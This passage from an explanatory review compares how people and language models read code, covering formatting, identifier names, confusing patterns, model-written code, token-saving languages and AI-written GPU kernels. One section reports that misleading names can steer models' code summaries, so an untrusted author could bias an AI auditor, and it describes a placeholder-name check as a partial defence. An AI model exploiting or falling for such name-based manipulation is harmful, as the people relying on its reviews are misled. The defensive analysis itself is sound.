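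Formatting can change an individual answer even when average results stay stable. In an example from Li, Deng and Nie, adding one space turned a wrong translation into a right one.

Gemini 1.5 was the main exception to the general result, but only when Pan and colleagues removed just one kind of formatting. In C#, it solved 77.4% of the tasks with full formatting and 76.4% with none, but 71.1% when only the indentation was missing. In Java, it solved 67.9% with either full formatting or none, but 62.8% when only the line breaks were missing. If the model had relied on layout to find a program's structure, removing all the formatting should have lowered its scores the most. Pan and colleagues suggest that partly formatted code is rare in training data, so the model was trained on fewer examples of it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 showed no significant drop in the same test.

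Models read compressed code more easily than they wrote it. When the input had no formatting, the models still formatted their own code as usual, and the possible saving in output tokens averaged only 2.5%. Pan and colleagues then told two models to leave the formatting out. GPT-4o used about 27% fewer output tokens and kept its accuracy in C++, C# and Java, but its accuracy in Python fell from 71.5% to 59.7%. Gemini 1.5 also deleted spaces that the grammar requires, writing `static bool` as `staticbool`, for example. Its success rate in C++ fell from 67.2% to 11.1%.

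All ten models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7, are well over a year old. Newer models may no longer make such elementary mistakes when writing compressed code. There is less reason to expect the finding about reading to change, because even these models could read unformatted code.

People and models therefore need different things from layout, but both needs can be met. A program can work out standard indentation from the AST without changing what the code does, and Pan and colleagues built a tool that removes formatting for the model and restores it for the reader. Such a tool can't restore layout that an author used to convey information, such as a blank line between two stages of a calculation or an aligned column of related numbers.

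### Names

Tools have more trouble restoring names. If a list of patients is called `x7`, nothing in the program may record that it holds patients. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of missing names, meaning placeholders like `x7`, with those of misleading names, using versions of the same code. One of their examples begins a function that calculates how far a set of numbers lies, on average, from its mean. Slightly simplified, the versions are:

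```
Accurate      def mean_absolute_deviation(numbers):
                  mean = sum(numbers) / len(numbers)

Missing       def func0(para0):
                  var0 = sum(para0) / len(para0)

Misleading    def even_odd_count(num):
                  even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

Shen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to finish three versions of a function, which differed only in whether the names were accurate, missing or misleading. A computer would do the same thing with all three. GPT-3.5 finished the function correctly when the names were accurate or missing. When they were misleading, it wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers in a list and returned the difference.

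#### People and small models on the same test

Experiments on people support the usual advice to choose descriptive names. Morzeck and colleagues cite earlier work in which the length and style of names greatly affected readability. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped developers find defects sooner, though how much sooner depended on the task and the developer's experience.

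In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) compared people and models directly by giving seven small language models a test that 50 computer science undergraduates had taken in an earlier study. Test-takers had to predict the exact output of a function for a given input. The test used 20 functions in Python and JavaScript, each under 15 lines long. Some versions replaced the original names with short, uninformative ones, and others with meaningful words that did not fit the code. The table shows the share of correct answers from the students and from the two models that could do the task reasonably well. The other five never reached 25%.

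| Reader | Accurate names | Missing names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Intermediate students | 45.1% | 43.1% | 37.5% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |

Missing names had almost no effect on the accuracy of the two models or of the students as a whole, but they slowed the students down and lowered the beginners' accuracy. Misleading names lowered each model's accuracy by 11 or 12 percentage points.

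The most experienced students apparently did best with misleading names. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take this as a sign that experts rely more on the structure of code than on its names, and they found no model that behaved the same way. They may be right, but the percentages are consistent with 15 correct answers out of 27, which is too small a sample to support much of a conclusion. The students were also all undergraduates who reported their own experience.

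Even with accurate names, the students were wrong more often than right about functions of fewer than 15 lines. These functions contained several branches and loops, and answers had to match exactly, but an auditor has to understand far more code than this.

#### Working out what code is for

Predicting a program's output is a narrow test of whether names help, because a careful reader can do it mechanically, line by line. Names should matter more when the reader has to say what the program is for. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on both tasks in *When Names Disappear*.

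The researchers began with a program that plays Minesweeper. GPT-4o identified the game when the program used names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`. When they replaced the names, GPT-4o described line by line how the program updated a grid and counted neighbours, but never mentioned Minesweeper. The description was correct, but an auditor would still have had most of the work to do.

The same thing happened across a collection of Python classes, which are bundles of related functions. GPT-4o's summaries scored 87.3 out of 100 with the original names and 58.7 with obscured names. The other three models lost between 11 and 20 points. GPT-4o graded all the summaries, including its own, so the exact scores are less trustworthy than the overall drop.

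Obscuring the names had a much smaller effect on solutions to programming contests. No model lost more than six points, and one gained slightly. Contest programmers tend to use names like `a` and `n` anyway, and a short solution often follows a well-known method that a reader can recognise from its structure. Names matter more in business software, because a loop that adds up invoices looks the same as one that adds up temperatures except for the names.

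More surprisingly, *When Names Disappear* reports that models usually predicted program outputs less accurately when the names changed, even though the outputs didn't depend on them. On contest programs, accuracy across four models fell by an average of 7 percentage points with plain placeholders such as `var1`, 14 with strings of characters that were hard to tell apart, and 3 with misleading names. A likely reason is that tracing a program mainly requires keeping its variables separate, and misleading words are at least easy to distinguish.

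Some of the loss apparently occurred because changing the names made it harder for models to recall published answers. The researchers suspected that models were remembering these answers, so they ran the same programs on new inputs, chosen to change the correct output. With the original names, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 of the contest samples, compared with 5 when the names were hard to tell apart and 2 when they were misleading. For Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. Tests like this can therefore exaggerate how much names help a model understand a program it has never seen.

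#### False names

Shen and colleagues produced the clearest evidence that a false name can do more harm than a missing one. They gave four models a piece of code and two descriptions, one correct and one of a different piece of code, and asked which fitted. In the misleading version, the names in the code also came from that other piece.

| Model | Accurate names | Missing names | Misleading names |
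|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The three stronger models almost always chose correctly without useful names, so the code itself contained enough information. With misleading names they were wrong about a quarter of the time, and GPT-3.5 did little better than random guessing. When Shen and colleagues asked for summaries instead, misleading names likewise shifted the wording towards the code the names came from.

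Names record what the author intended, so following one isn't always a mistake. If a function called `even_odd_count` starts by calculating an average, either the name or the calculation may be wrong, and an auditor would want to know about the mismatch. The models in the experiments were asked for a completion, a summary or a choice, so the results show which evidence they followed but not whether they would have pointed out the conflict if asked.

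Names mattered much less when the surrounding code determined the answer. In another test, Shen and colleagues asked models to identify a variable's type, such as a number or a list, from code that made the type clear whatever the variable was called. For example, a variable is a list if the program creates it as an empty list and then appends items to it. Renaming 317 such variables changed accuracy by about three percentage points at most, and sometimes raised it. None of these changes was statistically significant.

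Shen and colleagues also warned the models that the names might have been altered, gave examples, and asked them to replace the names with neutral ones before answering. This recovered only part of the loss in summaries. The models are old, and newer ones may be less affected. It would still be unwise for an auditor to rely on a model's summary of code from an untrusted author, since the author could influence the summary by choosing the names. Summarising the code a second time with placeholder names would be an easy check, and a large difference between the two summaries would show where to look. Shen and colleagues caution that their results don't establish that removing names is a safeguard in general.

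People and models benefit from much the same names, but models may need them less. The stronger models in the description test did just as well without the names, while in the student experiment beginners became less accurate and students in general took longer. Someone who checks only whether models can still use the code could remove every helpful name and notice little change.

### Structure

Neither tidy layout nor good names would make this line of C much safer to read:

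```
int R = 3 + V1++;
```

If `V1` starts at 5, then `R` becomes 8 and `V1` becomes 6. The `++` adds one to the variable, but the sum uses the old value. A reader could easily expect `R` to be 9.

*Understanding misunderstandings in source code* (Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues, 2017) calls such patterns "atoms of confusion", meaning the smallest pieces of code that lead programmers to misjudge what a program does. The table shows four, each with a plainer version that does the same thing.

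| Confusing | Clearer | What a reader may miss |
|---|---|---|
| `R = 3 + V1++;` | `R = 3 + V1; V1++;` | The sum uses the old value of `V1` |
| `2 - 4 / 2` | `2 - (4 / 2)` | The division comes first, so the answer is 0 and not −1 |
| `for (...) R++; R++;` | `for (...) { R++; } R++;` | Only the first `R++` is inside the loop |
| `12 & 3` | `0b1100 & 0b0011` | The numbers have no binary 1 in the same place, so the result is 0 |

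The last row is a good example of Babbage's principle that a sign should resemble what it stands for. The operator `&` compares two numbers one binary digit at a time, so a reader can see the answer when the numbers are written in binary.

#### How people read confusing code

For *Atoms of Confusion*, Gopstein and colleagues (2017) collected candidates for these patterns from winning entries to a contest for deliberately unreadable C programs. They then asked 73 programmers to work out by hand what about 50 short snippets would do. Some snippets contained a suspected atom and others a plainer version that did the same thing, so the researchers could attribute a difference in errors to the way the code was written. A separate group read whole contest programs with and without the atoms. The results suggested that these tiny patterns can cause serious misunderstandings in larger programs too.

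Langhout and Aniche (2021) repeated the experiment in Java with 132 computer science students. Seven of the 14 atoms they tested made mistakes more likely, by factors of 2.7 to 56. The other seven did not reliably mislead the students, even though such code can look awkward.

Atoms of confusion are also common outside contests. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) found millions of them in 14 popular C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel. Some style guides recommend them. The public code that models learn from therefore contains many examples of patterns that mislead people.

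A reader can give the correct answer about a piece of code without understanding it. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code* (2020), Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues asked programmers to explain their reasoning as they worked. Some reached the right output with a mistaken idea of how the code worked, for instance by guessing from the results of tests. An auditor can make the same error by running a program on a few inputs, seeing the expected results, and concluding that they read the code correctly.

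#### Where models find code surprising

Researchers can't time a model's hesitation as they would a person's, but they can measure how well it predicts each token. The usual measure is perplexity. If a model assigns a sequence of *n* tokens the probability *P*, its perplexity on that sequence is

```
perplexity = (1 / P)^(1/n)
```

A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability.

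In *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025) compared this measure with recordings of programmers' brain activity from an earlier experiment that also tracked their gaze. When the programmers' eyes reached an atom of confusion, electrical activity near the front of the scalp rose, peaking after roughly 600 milliseconds. Psychologists see a similar response when a sentence strongly suggests one ending but finishes with another that also makes sense.

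The team ran Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model for writing code, on the same snippets. Its perplexity jumped at the atoms, and larger jumps correlated with stronger responses in the programmers. They then used these jumps to find confusing passages without a list of known atoms, and the recordings showed that those passages also affected people.

This evidence is limited because high perplexity shows only that a model gave a token low probability, not that it misunderstood the code. A reader can be surprised by `V1++` in the middle of a sum and still know what it does.

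Le, Nguyen and Nguyen's experiment does measure errors, using a more drastic change to structure called control-flow flattening. Programmers use it to protect code from people who want to copy or tamper with it. It cuts a program into pieces and uses a numbered state to decide which piece runs next. Here is a small function before and after such a change:

```
def cost(price, count):
    total = price * count
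    if count > 10:
        total = total - 5
    return total

def cost(price, count):
    state = 0
    while True:
        if state == 0:
            total = price * count
            state = 2 if count > 10 else 1
        elif state == 1:
            return total
        elif state == 2:
            total = total - 5
            state = 1
```

Both functions give a discount of 5 on orders of more than ten items. The first runs its lines in the order they are written. In the second, the reader has to track `state` to see that the last block runs before the middle one.

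Flattening reduced accuracy by similar amounts for the students (from 40.5% to 34.2%), DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (from 63.8% to 57.0%) and SmolLM3-3B (from 45.0% to 37.6%). In Python, the models also did worse as the number of states increased.

People and models often found the same tasks hard, but only when the models had been trained to reason step by step. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen ranked the tasks by difficulty for the students and for each model, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation with the students' ranking was between 0.30 and 0.47 for the four reasoning models and 0.10 or less for the other three. Even at 0.47, many tasks were harder for one kind of reader than for the other.

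#### Editing code without breaking it

In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models make fewer mistakes when they edit code that people find easy to maintain. They asked models to refactor 5,000 Python files, that is, to improve how the code is organised without changing what it does. A model had broken a file if the file passed its tests before the change and failed them afterwards.

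The researchers graded the files with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that drops for features such as deeply nested conditions, very complicated functions or too many arguments. Earlier studies by members of the team found that the score agrees well with people's judgements of how maintainable code is. Half of the files scored at least 9, which counts as healthy, and the rest scored lower. The table shows how often each system broke a file.

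| System | Healthy files broken | Other files broken | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.8% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% | 24% |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 25% |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | Not significant |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% | Not significant |

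The five medium-sized open models broke healthy files about 15% to 30% less often than unhealthy ones. The last two rows, for Sonnet and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, are harder to interpret. Borg and colleagues ran these two on only 1,000 files to limit the cost, so they could have missed a modest difference. Sonnet did tend to break files less often as their CodeHealth score rose. Claude Code broke few files partly because it attempted less. It mostly renamed variables and tidied formatting, and more than 60% of its successful edits left the CodeHealth score unchanged.

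The main result has several limitations. Two of the researchers, Borg and Tornhill, work for CodeScene, which sells the metric. The files came from programming contests, where people write quickly and have little reason to make their code maintainable. The healthy and unhealthy files also solved different problems, unlike the paired snippets in the experiments on atoms. A hard problem may make code both tangled and easy to break, in which case tidying the code would help less than the table suggests. The researchers reduced but couldn't remove this risk by choosing only files of 60 to 120 lines.

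CodeHealth was also a poor guide to individual files. Borg and colleagues used it, with file length and perplexity, to predict which edits would fail. The predictions scored between 0.54 and 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor can use CodeHealth to see that one large group of files is riskier than another, but not to identify which edit to distrust.

Borg and colleagues found no meaningful link between CodeHealth and perplexity, which seems to contradict Abdelsalam and colleagues. The difference is probably because Borg and colleagues averaged perplexity over whole files, while Abdelsalam and colleagues looked at individual tokens, where a jump is obvious. If five tokens in a 1,000-token file have a perplexity of 1,000 and the rest have a perplexity of 2, the perplexity of the whole file is about 2.06, barely higher than the 2 it would be without those five.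 Borg and colleagues also suggest that file averages hide confusion in particular places.

Of the three features, structure has the most similar effects on people and models. On this evidence, code that people find easy to follow is also easier for most models to predict, trace and change. This similarity may weaken as models improve, because a model that rarely breaks tangled code gains little from untangling it, but people auditing that code will still need the simpler version.

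The overlap also limits a model's usefulness as a second reviewer. If a model and a person tend to make mistakes in the same places, the model's approval helps least where the person most needs another opinion. Auditors could still use a jump in perplexity as a warning to read those lines more slowly.

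## AI-written code and programming languages designed for models

Most AI-written code is in ordinary languages such as Python, and models by default format it and name things much as people do. In 2026 several programmers released languages for models to write in, most of them designed to save tokens. AI systems also write code tuned for speed, which can be hard to read in any language.

### What models write by default

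*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared Python written by five models with human code for the same 2,735 tasks. The tasks were 1,000 functions from open-source projects and 1,735 puzzles from LeetCode, a programming practice site. All the human code dated from before 2022, when hardly anyone used AI to write programs. GPT-5, Claude 4.6, DeepSeek-V4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 each received a plain description of every task, with no request to make the code readable.

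This produced more than 13,000 pairs, so the team used a scoring program instead of human readers. The program combines measurements such as line length, alignment, the variety of symbols and how well the comments match the code. The team trained it on snippets from a set of 360 that people had judged readable or unreadable. On snippets held back from training, it matched the human judgements 74% of the time.

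| Source of the tasks | Average score, AI | Average score, human | Pairs where AI scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 0.22 | −0.15 | 57.5% |
| LeetCode | 3.25 | 3.15 | 51.2% |

The difference was statistically reliable but small, and it varied between models. On LeetCode, GPT-5's code scored higher than the human code in only 42% of pairs.

The score probably makes the models look better than they are. Measurements of formatting alone predicted the human judgements with 72% accuracy, almost as well as the full set of measurements did. Models format code very consistently, which raises their score, but an automatic formatter could do the same for anyone's code.

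Human and AI code differed more in their faults than in their scores. Two of the researchers read 1,000 pairs of snippets and labelled what was wrong with the less readable one in each. For the AI snippet, they used the highest-scoring of the five models' answers to see which faults remain in the best available code. They recorded 221 faults of the usual kinds in human code and 144 in AI code. Because these are few labels for 1,000 snippets, the mix of faults is more informative than their number.

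| Fault | Share of human faults | Share of AI faults |
|---|---|---|
| Needlessly complex logic | 19% | 33% |
| Comments that repeat the code | 1% | 17% |
| Missing or inadequate comments | 27% | 7% |
| Inconsistent style | 26% | 10% |
| Vague or misleading names | 10% | 15% |
| Poor organisation | 11% | 11% |
| Unexplained constants or duplicated code | 6% | 7% |

The models also tended to call unfamiliar libraries without explaining them, use several variables for the same purpose, and insert unnecessary blank lines. The standard categories did not cover these patterns.

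An example in the paper shows how this looks. A model had to write a function that says whether a number is positive or negative and whether it is even or odd. Its first attempt ended like this:

```
# Create variants of the output
output = f"{result} and {parity}"
return output
```

When the researchers asked for a more readable version, the model removed the comment and the extra variable and returned the text directly. The comment was misleading because the line below it builds a single piece of text, so an auditor who believed the comment would look for variants that don't exist.

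Ye and colleagues point out that review tools were designed around the habits of human programmers, who tend to explain too little, so the tools look for missing comments and untidy formatting. Models write too much, so their code can pass those checks and still take longer to read than it should. The comparison covered single functions of up to 100 lines, so it can't show whether models also organise whole projects badly. In whole projects, an auditor has to trace dependencies between files.

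### A Python grammar with fewer tokens

Some designers have tried to let AI models write code with fewer tokens, even if people then find it harder to read. SimPy, a 2024 version of Python made for this purpose, was the first grammar designed for AI models, according to its designers.

Sun and colleagues started from the grammar of Python 3.12, whose rules specify how to write every construct in the language. They changed only the keywords, operators, punctuation and line breaks in those rules. Each rule kept its meaning, so the abstract syntax tree (AST) stayed the same.

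SimPy saves tokens in several ways. In Python, an operator such as `+=` can take up two tokens, and a keyword needs spaces to separate it from its neighbours. SimPy gives each of these its own token, which needs no spaces. Python marks the start of an indented block with a line break and an indent, and SimPy merges the two into one mark. It also drops redundant marks, such as the colon after an `if` condition, which is unnecessary once the block has its own starting mark.

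Here is `myfunc` with SimPy's new tokens written as words in capitals:

```
Python    def myfunc(alist):
              return len(alist)

SimPy     DEF myfunc alist START RETURN len(alist) END
```

Commas were harder to remove. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so a space often adds no token, and the designers wanted to use one in place of the comma in lists. But Python joins two pieces of quoted text separated only by a space, so the list `['1' '2']` contains one item, the text `12`. Because lists are much more common than joining, the designers let the space separate list items and gave joining its own token. A Python programmer would therefore misread the SimPy list, which has two items, as having one.

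The team used a tool that builds parsers to check whether any text in the new grammar could be read two ways, and found none. They also converted Python code to SimPy and back, and recovered the same text apart from spacing.

The savings varied widely among the 14 tokenizers the team tried. The table shows how many tokens four of them needed for the same large collection of Python files.

| Tokenizer | Python | SimPy | Saving |
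|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.33 billion | 0.87 billion | 34.7% |
| CodeLlama | 0.97 billion | 0.84 billion | 13.5% |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 billion | 0.63 billion | 10.4% |
| StarCoder | 0.83 billion | 0.76 billion | 8.6% |

SimPy saved the most tokens with the tokenizers that encoded Python least efficiently. GPT-4's tokenizer needed about 47% fewer tokens than GPT-2's for the same Python code, a larger saving than SimPy achieved with any tokenizer. GPT-4's tokenizer has a vocabulary twice as large, which has drawbacks, but the code is unchanged, so it is no harder for people to read.

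A model also has to be trained on SimPy, whose grammar adds 78 new tokens to the model's vocabulary. Sun and colleagues trained three small models and tested them on 164 programming problems, with ten attempts per problem. All three solved fewer problems when trained only on SimPy than when trained only on Python. Training on Python first and then on the whole SimPy collection restored their accuracy. One model went from 12 problems solved to 15, and another from 22 to 23. These gains are tiny, and the models also had a second round of training that the Python-only versions lacked. When the second round used only a tenth of the SimPy collection, all three did far worse than with Python alone.

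Using SimPy therefore required retraining a model. Three of its five designers later took part in experiments by Pan, Sun and colleagues, which needed no retraining because they did not change the grammar.

### The new languages of 2026

The languages that followed use ordinary characters, so any existing model can try to write them. Their designers disagree about whether a person should be able to read the code.

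ilo (2026), by Daniel John Morris, is for AI agents to write and makes no concession to human authors. Morris released it as open source in February and still calls it experimental. It aims to minimise the total number of tokens an agent spends, including those spent on mistakes. Functions are short, a checker looks for type errors before anything runs, and an error message can be a single code such as `ILO-T004`. Another new language, NERD, also aims for the fewest tokens.

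GlyphLang is a programming language designed for AI to write and people to review, according to *Show HN*, its developer goose0004's launch post on the programmers' forum Hacker News. The developer had kept running into Claude's usage limits and wanted programs to use fewer tokens. By the developer's own figures, GlyphLang needs about 45% fewer tokens than Python and 63% fewer than Java.

The post illustrates this with code for a web server that looks up a user by number. With the database query shortened, it looks like this:

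```
Python                              GlyphLang

@app.route('/users/<id>')           @ GET /users/:id {
def get_user(id):                     $ user = db.query(...)
    user = db.query(...)              > user
    return jsonify(user)            }
```

GlyphLang saves tokens here mainly by letting the programmer leave things out. There is no function name, the user's number appears once in the heading instead of twice, and the server automatically converts the answer to the web format JSON. The symbols are the language's most conspicuous feature, but they contribute little to the saving. The `$` that marks a variable is an extra character that Python does without, and the `>` replaces `return`, which is probably a single token already, as one commenter pointed out.

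The heading helps an auditor because it closely matches how web developers already write requests, such as `GET /users/7`. But the conversion to JSON is now hidden, so a reviewer who doesn't know the language can't tell that it happens.

Other commenters doubted that new symbols help models. Models' training data contains vast amounts of Python and no GlyphLang, so a user must supply a manual and examples, which also take up tokens. One commenter argued that short symbols have unwanted associations too. For example, `@` appears in email addresses and in Python. goose0004 replied that the context makes the meaning clear. Neither side offered measurements on these points, and the developer's figures cover only program length, not how often a model writes the programs correctly.

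NanoLang, by Jordan Hubbard, a co-founder of the operating system FreeBSD, is meant to suit both people and language models. It requires tests, has a small and unambiguous grammar, and converts to C for speed. In *jordanhubbard/nanolang*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 the project's guide for language models and asking for a program that draws a fractal. The program did not compile. He then let the coding agent Claude Code read the compiler's error messages and the project's example programs, and it produced a working version.

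One program is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model can use an unfamiliar language if it has examples and a compiler to correct it. Reading the examples and retrying also use tokens, which a count of the finished program leaves out. Mandatory tests could help an auditor more than the syntax does, because each test records what somebody expected the code to do. But if the same model wrote the code and the test, the test may share the code's mistake.

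In *Agent-Native by Design* (November 2026), Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues describe their language, Jac, which extends Python for building applications in which a model decides what happens next. Their example is a coding assistant that plans, explores files, edits them and verifies the result. A model then chooses whether to edit again or finish.

In a version built with the popular framework LangGraph, the choices after verification appear in three places: the list of answers the model may give, the descriptions it receives, and the steps the program can carry out. A developer who wants to let the assistant return to exploring has to change all three. In Jac, one line does it:

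```
verifying ++> exploring;
```

This makes changes easier for the developer and removes a hidden dependency for the auditor, who can find every permitted step in one place. The auditor still can't tell from the text which step the model will choose.

The team reports that Claude Code used 48% fewer tokens to build five applications in Jac than with OpenAI's standard toolkit, and that OpenAI's agent Codex used 51% fewer. These are also the designers' own figures, but they include the tokens for testing and revision, so they are a better measure of the resources needed to build a program than the length of the finished code. Jac saves tokens by removing repeated code, which also leaves fewer lines for a person to read.

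### One function in Python and ilo

ilo's documentation introduces the language with a function that adds tax to the price of an order. Below are its Python and ilo versions, with a compressed Python version between them for comparison.

```
Python        def total(price, quantity, rate):
                  sub = price * quantity
                  tax = sub * rate
                  return sub + tax

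Compressed    def tot(p,q,r):s=p*q;t=s*r;return s+t

ilo           tot p:n q:n r:n>n;      (name, inputs and type of result)
              s=*p q;                 (subtotal)
              t=*s r;                 (tax)
              +s t                    (total)
```

The documentation puts the ilo version on a single line, without the notes in brackets. `p:n` means `p` is a number, and `>n` means the function returns a number. Operators come before the values they act on, so `*p q` multiplies `p` by `q`. The function returns the value of its last expression. For three items at 20 each and a tax rate of 0.1, all three versions calculate a subtotal of 60, a tax of 6 and a total of 66.

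Morris counts 30 tokens and 90 characters in the Python version, and 10 tokens and 20 characters in the ilo version. The ilo character count is wrong, as the line has 36 characters. The Python function has 90 characters without its indentation and 102 with it.

Nearly all of the difference comes from names and spacing. With short names and no optional spaces, the compressed Python has 37 characters, one more than the ilo version. Spread over four lines, it has 41. However, eight of ilo's 36 characters state the types, which the Python leaves out. Adding types in the usual way, with `float` for a number, would bring the 37-character Python to 62.

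The count of 10 tokens also looks too low. The ilo line contains 28 names and symbols, compared with 24 in the original Python. To reach 10 tokens, a model's tokenizer would have to merge them into fragments averaging 3.6 characters, which is unlikely in a line with no word longer than three letters.

Character count is a poor guide to token count. A common English word such as `quantity` is usually a single token, as is `q`, so shortening the name saves seven characters but probably no tokens. Shortening names reduces human readability more than any other change between the Python and ilo versions, and a language designed to save tokens has little reason to do it.

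Suppose that the model makes a mistake and multiplies the subtotal by the quantity instead of the tax rate:

```
Python    tax = sub * quantity
ilo       t=*s q
```

A reviewer unfamiliar with the program can see that the Python line is wrong, because nobody calculates tax that way. In ilo the error is one letter, and the reviewer has to look back to the heading and guess that `q` stands for quantity. ilo's checker would accept the line because every value is a number, and the customer would pay 240 instead of 66.

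In Green's terms, the Python version is far more role-expressive. `tax` names an intermediate result and `return` marks the final one, while in ilo only the last position marks `+s t` as the answer. Python's arithmetic also maps more closely onto how people learn to write it. The compressed Python loses the names but keeps the familiar arithmetic and the word `return`, so the names account for only part of the difference.

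ilo is better on some dimensions. Writing the operator first removes the need for rules about which operation comes first, and with them the kind of misreading that `1+2 * 3` invites. Its functions must declare what they depend on, and there are no global variables. This deals with hidden dependencies like the one on `len` in `myfunc`. The stated types also tell an auditor something that the Python version leaves out.

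Babbage would have objected to ilo's use of one symbol for two meanings. Another function in the documentation reads `pos x:?>b;>x 0`. The first `>` introduces the type of the result, and the second tests whether `x` is greater than 0.

None of the three versions shows that the tax rate must be a fraction, which an auditor would want to know. If a caller writes 10% as 10 instead of 0.1, each function returns 660 without raising an error. A short comment or a name such as `rate_as_fraction` would help. ilo accepts comments and longer names, so the omission reflects how people and models use the language as well as its grammar.

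The experiments with placeholders suggest that models may need the names less than people do. A converter could expand ilo into indented Python with conventional arithmetic notation, but it could not determine that `t` means tax.

### Code written for speed

Saving tokens does not make a program fast. In Morris's own benchmarks, compiled ilo took 1.8 microseconds on a numerical test that Rust, a language known for speed, finished in 0.5. When speed is the aim, the code changes in ways that have little to do with its length. Here are two ways to add up a list:

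```
Plain                    Tuned

total = 0                a = b = c = d = 0
for x in xs:             for i in range(0, len(xs), 4):
    total += x               a += xs[i]
                             b += xs[i+1]
                             c += xs[i+2]
                             d += xs[i+3]
                         total = a + b + c + d
```

In a compiled language, the version on the right can be faster because many processors can do several additions at once if none depends on another's result. But a reader can't tell from the code why there are four running totals, because that number depends on the processor. The code also works only if the length of the list is a multiple of four. With five items, the Python above would stop with an error, and the same code in some languages would read whatever came next in memory. Better names would not help much, because `a`, `b`, `c` and `d`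 don't stand for anything in the problem.

A kernel, in this context, is a small program that performs one heavy calculation on a graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip. It is unrelated to Lean's kernel. Its author decides where to store each number and when to move it. In Gluon, a language OpenAI uses for kernels, a program can specify which storage location on the chip holds the entry in row 6, column 7 of a table. The formula may be short, but most of the code concerns the hardware.

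AI companies now use models to write these programs. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic credits its model with almost all the kernels it needed to move to a new AMD processor. Anthropic says the work took about three days instead of up to a year. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that, for selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than versions by human experts. Both companies are describing their own products.

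It is harder to establish whether anyone understands the resulting code. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand*, reported that OpenAI engineers could not make sense of one of their own GPU kernels, based on an interview with Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Nanos recalled engineers scrolling through a kernel for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He said they knew the hardware and the concepts well but had no idea what the code did, even going line by line.

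The kernel that Nanos mentioned in the interview was very probably for Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed to run language models, rather than for a GPU. In August, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, described a visit to OpenAI's lab to test the chip. Some of its kernels are about 3,000 lines long. OpenAI had no kernel for multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's memory-saving way of relating the words in a text, until it had to run DeepSeek's model for the test. Codex then wrote the kernels without help from OpenAI's kernel engineers. This matches the interview, in which Nanos mentioned the same kind of kernel and a DeepSeek model.

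The anecdote is good evidence that OpenAI ran important code that no one present could explain, but it only weakly suggests that the code was beyond human understanding. If no engineer had worked on the kernel, the people in the room may never have studied it, and they might have been able to work it out in a week. The account is also one visitor's impression and doesn't quote the engineers.

OpenAI had other reasons to trust the kernels. Shan and colleagues mention correctness checks and a custom tool for catching errors, and they confirmed that models did as well on a set of mathematics problems when run on Jalapeño as on Nvidia's chips. Kernels are easier to test this way than most software because a slow, plain version of the same calculation can supply the right answers. Such tests can still miss errors. The tuned sum above, for example, would pass every test that used lists of 4, 8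 or 100 items.

The design of the chip may also affect how easily people can audit code. OpenAI describes Jalapeño as a predictable target for both human and AI programmers. Engineers specify which data each part of the chip holds and when the parts communicate, and the AI works out the detailed placement and timing. In principle, an auditor could read the engineers' specification and rely on tests to check the details.

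Specialists disagree about whether such a layer will last. Compilers have traditionally translated a readable description of a model into fast code, and Shan and colleagues argue that Jalapeño's success would show that the industry no longer needs to obsess over perfect compilers. Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, quotes the opposite view from the developers of TVM, an open-source machine-learning compiler. They want to keep a small, stable compiler that everyone shares, so that agents don't spend tokens reinventing the same tools for every kernel. Their argument is about saving tokens, but a shared layer would also help auditors, who could study it once and then recognise its parts in each new kernel. An agent that writes directly for the hardware can organise every kernel differently.

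## How AI-written formal proofs differ from human ones

Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, unlike the tests of a chip program, so a mathematician who is satisfied with a theorem's formal statement can accept the theorem without reading the proof. People read proofs mainly to learn why a theorem is true or to reuse the argument, and researchers have begun to measure how well AI-written proofs serve these purposes.

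### What each proof format leaves to read

Formal proofs come in several formats, which differ in how much of the argument appears on the page.

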